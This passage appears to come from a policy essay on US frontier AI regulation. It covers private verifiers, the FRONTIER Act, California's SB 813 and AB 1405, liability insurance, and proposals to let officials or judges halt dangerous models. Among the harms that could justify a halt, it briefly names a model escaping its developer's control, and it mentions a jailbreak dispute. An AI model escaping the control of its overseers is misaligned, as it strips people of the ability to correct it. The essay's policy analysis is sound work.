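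Large developers would have to file their ownership details and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. Unlike with a licence, officials would receive the filing but would not decide whether to approve the company.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years and publish their reasons. This is a good answer to the fear that a regulator will keep extending its own reach, because lowering a threshold would require a vote in Congress. The lowest tier could still grow if officials left the thresholds unchanged while chips became cheaper. And if a model below the threshold proved dangerous, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to act.

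### Private inspectors

Somebody still has to judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy supervision from one of them. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting them. Officials would need enough expertise to judge the regulators, but not every model.

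Ball (2025) proposed a similar but voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A private body would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence) when customers misused its models. Developers could still face civil rights and consumer protection claims.

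The FRONTIER Act would require verification for very large developers. A verifier would report at least every six months and would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The verifier would have to assess whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is difficult to apply because nobody can reliably measure the benefits or the risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model.

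Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted independent verification, praises this feature. But catastrophes are too rare to expose most bad verifiers. If a careless verifier allowed a 1% chance of disaster each year, it would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). Commerce would learn more by giving each verifier a test model with a hidden flaw and checking whether the verifier found it.

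Verifiers would also have few clients. If only about five companies needed a verifier, losing one client might take away a fifth or more of a verifier's income, which would give it a strong reason to be lenient. Commerce would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, but those can't remove the hope of repeat business. The Indian experiment with environmental auditors suggests paying verifiers from a common fund instead. Commerce could collect the money from developers and assign a verifier to each, although that would give officials more influence over the verifiers.

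California has enacted a much weaker version. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but the legislature removed that provision. The enacted law could help build a profession of AI auditors, but developers can avoid being checked because the law doesn't require them to hire a verification organisation.

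A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not have financial or other ties that would compromise their independence, or retaliate against whistleblowers. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the official digest of the signed law mentions only a ban during the audit. Even this light system needs funding, which the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. That is close to the whole budget of the US testing centre.

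In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the writer Anton Leicht likes Ball's general approach but doubts that it would work when it mattered most. He argues that a lab that believed it was about to change the world might not care about lawsuits afterwards, so it could opt out. The government would therefore need its own power to step in and much of the same expertise as the private bodies. But if those bodies handled the everyday problems, politicians might let the government's expertise decline.

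Leicht also worries that developers could cite national security to claim that a model was too sensitive to show to a private inspector, and that the government could exempt its favourites on those grounds. The government could also require inspectors to have expensive security, which would let it decide who could enter the market.

The FRONTIER Act would stop very large developers from opting out, but it would not by itself keep expertise inside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the government must be able to act when private checks fail, even once a healthy private market exists.

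Private inspectors do not necessarily protect privacy either. Ball's list of safeguards such a scheme might encourage includes monitoring people's use of models for illicit requests. The Constitution restricts searches by the government but usually not by private companies. Courts sometimes treat a private body working under government orders as part of the state, but users could not count on that. Congress would have to prohibit verifiers from collecting or sharing users' conversations.

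### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability doesn't require a regulator, because developers decide how careful to be and courts judge afterwards whether they were careful enough. Officials learn nothing in advance and can't threaten a company with a lawsuit that nobody has filed. But courts cannot collect more than a company is worth, and they rarely deal with near misses.

Ball's proposed bargain with developers depends on their fear of being sued, which Leicht sees as a flaw. If unpredictable lawsuits drive companies into private oversight, legislators have a reason to leave bad liability law unchanged. Developers of other new technologies would still face that law, without a liability shield.

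Under SB 813, an audit against the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Victims keep their rights, but developers have less reason to volunteer for audits than if an audit shielded them from liability.

Compulsory insurance would help when a company could not pay for the harm it caused. The United States has required it for nuclear accidents since 1957. Reactor operators buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, which leaves the public exposed to any damage above it.

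Insurers would have a financial reason to inspect AI developers. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing at least that much damage would cost its insurer an average of $100 million a year, while one with a 0.1% chance would cost $10 million. If the insurer could tell them apart, the safer company would pay a much lower premium, without an order from any official.

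Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate those chances. They would also lose the same $10 billion whether the damage came to $10 billion or $10 trillion, so they would undervalue precautions against the worst outcomes. A flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of losses at once, which is hard for an insurer to survive. Insurance is therefore more promising for ordinary hacking losses than for engineered pandemics.

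### A narrow power to stop a model

None of these measures would stop a company that insisted on releasing a model after a test showed it was dangerous. Several proposals would let the government block the release, but they differ on who decides and when a court gets involved.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, for limited periods and subject to court review.

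Anthropic has privately shared a stricter draft with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The rules would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue is above $500 million, or whose annual spending on AI research is above $1 billion.

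Under that procedure, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence about the Fable jailbreak before Anthropic lost its product. The ban on action by other agencies matters just as much, because an official with a weak case could otherwise use an older law. A court might still have to decide whether an export order that cuts off only foreigners counts as halting a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these protections because it was the target in June, but they would protect its competitors too.

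The draft's list of dangers omits automated AI research, one of the four dangers Amodei listed in June. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act address it with lighter measures. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand incident reporting. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

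On 19 November, the same day as Trahan's summary, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Whether that authority is narrow will depend on who can use it and whether a judge must approve its use first. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

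If officials can act only when disaster is close, they may act too late, particularly on an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. But the earlier officials can act, the weaker their evidence may be, and the easier it is to hide a political motive. Congress could let an official order a developer to fix a specific flaw, but require a judge's approval to halt the model if the developer refused. For emergencies, Congress could copy American wiretap law, which in some cases lets officials begin without a judge's approval but requires them to apply for it within 48 hours.

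### Restraining the regulator

The Constitution already places some limits on licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case there, and that any ban before the court's decision had to be brief. If publishing an AI model counts as speech, an AI licensing agency would need a similar procedure.

It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects publishing an AI model's parameters. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. Source code is also easier to treat as speech than a file of billions of parameters, because programmers read and discuss code.

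Even disclosure rules can exceed a government's legal authority. In 2024 another appeals panel found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A rule requiring AI developers to disclose test results and accident reports should be easier to defend in court, because it doesn't make them take a position on a political controversy.

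Written criteria are the main protection against officials who want to punish a critic. Officials whose power covers only pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control have no excuse to object to a chatbot's politics. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether benefits outweigh risks is much looser. An official could use it to reject a verifier's methods, leaving that verifier's clients to look for another verifier.

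Requiring officials to give notice and written reasons makes them commit to one explanation. During the Fable dispute, officials disagreed about what would end the restriction. If they had been required to state a single reason, a judge could have tested it. Written reasons may also expose incompetence, since outside experts can check them.

Fast judicial review addresses the threat of delay. Anthropic won its first court order against the Pentagon within a month, but a month is a long time to keep a new model off the market. A statute could make a suspension lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Judges know little about AI either, so they would need independent experts. They would also need a secure way to examine dangerous test results.

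Limits on data collection answer the surveillance objection if they are more specific than the word "relevant" in section 215. An AI law could list the records a regulator may demand, exclude users' conversations, and ban using the records for other purposes. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to know, although state attorneys general could also choose to receive them.

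The Constitution also limits inspections somewhat. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, and a government could argue that frontier AI should be treated the same way.

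Separating the regulator from intelligence and police bodies reduces the temptation to exploit what the regulator finds, but it would also deprive the regulator of some of the government's best hackers. A workable compromise would let intelligence agencies lend staff and advise on threats but bar them from receiving unreleased models or user data. The AI Kill Switch Act makes separation harder by giving the power it creates to Homeland Security, which is a police body.

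Expiry dates would address the fear that emergency powers will become permanent. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had a three-year expiry date, but it applied to the preemption of state laws. Congress could put a similar limit on the regulator's power to halt models while letting the reporting duties last longer. However, that power could come up for renewal just after an attack, when few legislators would want to vote against it.

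Published reports help against both regulatory capture and secret abuse. From 2028, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress with anonymised totals of the incidents officials had reviewed. This would reveal more about the companies than about the regulator. Congress could also ask how often officials demanded records, rejected a verifier or tried to halt a model. A legal duty to publish would have made it harder for the US testing centre to stop releasing its safety reports.

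### If the executive ignores the limits

Some safeguards keep working when officials don't cooperate. Congress must vote again to restore a power that has expired, and a regulator can't misuse conversations it never received. If only a judge can halt a model, a company can lawfully ignore an order from anyone else. Requirements to give notice, explain decisions and produce annual reports are weaker, because they depend on officials to comply, and somebody must sue if they refuse.

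Even a company with the law on its side may give in if it depends on government contracts. The courts have begun to address this informal pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its politics. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the June draft would have ordered a study of similar pressure on AI companies. A study would be useful, but a right to sue would do more to deter officials from applying it.

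Congress can't easily make the regulator independent of the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator little independence anyway, since the Secretary of Commerce, whose department sent the Fable letter, would appoint the official in charge.

State governments are a more dependable check because the president can't dismiss their officials. They could also act if a federal regulator did nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI outline would let states adopt stronger protections. Anthropic's draft would override some state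 laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could sue developers for breaking the act's reporting rules. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A president who wanted to protect a friendly company could have the Justice Department file a weak case and pursue it slowly. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case continue unless the federal case reached a judgment within a fixed time.
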